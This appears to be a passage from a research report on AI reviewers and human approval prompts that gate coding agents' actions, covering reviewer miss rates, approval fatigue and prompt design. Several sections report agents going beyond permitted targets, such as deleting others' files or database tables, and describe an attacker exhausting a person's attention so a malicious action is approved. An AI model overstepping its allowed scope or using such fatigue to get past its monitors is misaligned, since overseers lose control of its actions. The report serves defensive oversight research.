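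Cursor's developers did use a form of confidence during testing. They ran the same case repeatedly and looked for verdicts that changed. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the policy or the prompt was unclear and rewrote it before release. An operator could instead run the same test on live actions, treat a six-to-four split as a confidence of 0.60, and call a person.

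The arrangement closest to triage was a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes how a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the prototype when auto mode became available. As described, the model chose which actions to send based on their sensitivity, not its own uncertainty.

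Other users in the article also decide when to rely on auto mode based on the kind of work. When a session touches production infrastructure, an engineer at the software company Gusto turns auto mode off and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

| System | What the reviewer returns | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
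| Claude Code | Allow or block, usually with the name of the matching rule | For commands the user has marked "ask", and after repeated blocks |
| Codex | Approve or deny with a reason, plus ratings of authorization and risk | When the agent stops and asks after a denial |
| Cursor | Allow or block, with an explanation | After some blocks |
| Nuro's prototype | Routine or sensitive | For every sensitive action |

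Claude Code may internally compare a score with a cut-off when it chooses between "allow" and "block". Yang and colleagues mention "approval thresholds" that Claude Code sets for a particular reviewer model, but they don't explain what the thresholds apply to. If the reviewer gives no usable verdict, however, Claude Code blocks the action, and its documentation doesn't describe sending actions with mid-range scores to the user.

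The research prototype in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, does ask a person when confidence is low. A model sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting files, and users set a rule for each category. If the model's confidence in its sorting is below 0.6, the software asks the user. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below that threshold. In a simulation where users had forbidden a category, the threshold cut the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model's confidence was therefore 0.6 or higher in nearly four fifths of the cases missed without the threshold.

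### Limits that the user never stated

Independent tests of these reviewers gave much worse results than the vendors' own tests, mainly because the requests were vaguer. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up files or branches, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. Of the changes that went beyond the intended targets, 81% got through. Over a third of all the changes were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer. Among the 160 actions the reviewer judged, it allowed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

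Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. Their block rates for acceptable and unacceptable actions didn't differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that they could tell the two apart. Switching to a stronger model from the same company didn't really help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

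The reviewers had little chance of getting most of these cases right. For 132 of the 143 unacceptable actions, the rule they broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. A reviewer with good confidence scores should be unsure about such a case.

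Repeated judgments give a hint of whether these reviewers were unsure when they missed an unacceptable action. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 unacceptable actions in three rounds and missed 13, 10 and 16, so at least six verdicts changed between the last two rounds. Repeated sampling might have flagged some of those for a person. Codex's reviewer missed 77 or 78 of 84 such actions in every round. Individual verdicts could still have changed, but the steady total suggests that it was consistently wrong about most of them.

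Having the user state the limits at the start helps more than any of this. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request to specify which objects the agent was allowed to change, then had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Unacceptable actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
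| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents themselves received the longer requests, they proposed no unacceptable actions in 384 new runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions often won't be. Even so, asking the user one question before the work starts, such as "only your own files?", looks like a better use of their time than a series of approval prompts. For "clean up old branches", the question would be whether the user means the remote ones.

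A clear request doesn't help when the command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users requested by name and auto mode allowed. One, a deployment tool, also overwrote a source file. The other, a database update, also deleted three tables. A person looking at either prompt would have seen nothing wrong. The paper's solution is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of what changed, such as a database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

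### What people stop

Sending a reviewer's doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person notices what the reviewer missed. Anthropic tested how well people do this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a project set up for the study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The auto mode reviewer judged the same commands.

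| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the reviewer stopped 89%. For triage, the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed matter most. If its confidence had been perfect, it would have sent only those 116 to a person, and with these testers the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. People caught 5% of what the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of what it blocked, so they tended to notice the commands that were also easy for the reviewer.

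There are good reasons to expect other people to do better than the testers did. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone who knows a project is more likely to recognize a command that would damage it. The testers also saw the planted command among routine prompts, and a person who gets three prompts a week, each marked as doubtful, might read them more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, although they didn't know what the study measured.

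The comparison also favours the reviewer in some ways. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the reviewer's written rules cover many kinds of destructive command. The reviewer approved more than half of the unacceptable actions when tested on the vague requests that Yang and colleagues used. The 89% therefore applies to obviously dangerous commands, where a reviewer needs the least help from a person.

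Like the study, Anthropic's usage data show that people rarely refuse. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the task, not about danger, but they still suggest that people engage more with a question about the direction of the work than with a single command.

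Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### How quickly attention runs out

In the 1,053-tester study, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, part of the drop could come from testers who clicked through prompts quickly and so reached 50 sooner.

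Turan's simulation starts with a person who catches everything and becomes less reliable as the checks add up. The testers also became less reliable, but they caught 17% at the start, and that low starting point matters more than the decline.

In the previous section's queue, 20 of the 10,000 actions are harmful. Suppose a person stops 17% of the harmful actions they see in their first 50 checks and 5% of those they see later. If they check all 680 actions above the threshold of 1.5 in random order, they stop 0.8 harmful actions on average, in 23 hours of work. If they check only the 50 most suspicious actions, which include about 5 harmful ones, they stop 0.9 on average in under two hours.

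| The 50 checks | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Same ranking, person stops 17% | 0.9 |
| Perfect ranking, person stops 17% | 3.4 |
| Same ranking, person stops 90% | 4.8 |

In this example, ranking by confidence saves nearly all the work, but making the person's checks reliable would prevent more harm than perfecting the ranking.

An attacker can also use up a person's attention on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, one malicious action follows a run of harmless ones, and the person can reliably handle 25 reviews. If the system escalates 88% of harmless actions, a run of 50 harmless actions gives the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates 26%, the person stops the attack until about 100 harmless actions precede it. This simulation assumes the same fatigue as the earlier one, so only the direction of its result is informative.

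Developers' own accounts also suggest that many of them don't look closely. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). When asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

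Among respondents who carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without a close look, only slightly below the 67% among other respondents. The figure was 70% among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who inspect changes line by line, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to sensitive data and changes to production settings without a close look. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact rates may not hold for developers in general.

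Past approvals are therefore poor labels for setting a threshold. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the person wants. An operator who used the testers' decisions to label a test set would have labeled 86% of the dangerous commands safe, so the labels have to come from people with time to investigate.

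### Fewer prompts and better prompts

Yan's experiment tested whether people decide better when a reviewer selects which actions they check. 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused all 18. Another group decided on only 10, including all 7 that went too far, after a model let the other 8 through.

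The model escalated every unwanted action and only three others. People still approved 46% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that fewer and better-chosen prompts made people more careful.

This doesn't rule out a benefit in longer sessions. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a person gets ten prompts instead of several hundred. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. More than 80% of people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a step they hadn't asked for but may have liked. With that action excluded, the rates were 40% and 32%.

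Changing what the prompt shows had a larger effect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file that contained the full invoice data but had a harmless name that didn't reveal this.

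| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the result of the action | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

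Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from replacing a log with an organized summary, could be due to chance. Half of the requests were violations, far more than in real use, so people had more reason to be suspicious than someone who approves commands all day.

The longer prompts take about twice as long to check as the shortest one, so a person can check half as many actions in the same time. A person can make either one careful check, which catches 76% of violations, or two quick checks in the same time, which catch 45% each. If both actions are equally likely to be harmful, the two quick checks stop more harm. The careful check is better when the second action is less than about two thirds as likely to be harmful as the first. Longer prompts are therefore worthwhile when the reviewer's confidence score picks out a few actions that are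 clearly more likely to be harmful than the rest.

None of these experiments showed people the reviewer's confidence, so they don't show whether a prompt should display it. A low number might make someone look harder, but a high one might persuade them to approve, which would do the most damage when the reviewer is confidently wrong, as with "allow, 0.97" beside the command that deletes the remote branches. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI system unless the explanations also made its conclusions easier to check. Their own summary states where the file came from and who would receive it, without a verdict, and the person compares those facts with the restriction. A similar prompt for the branch deletion would list each remote branch and who last changed it.
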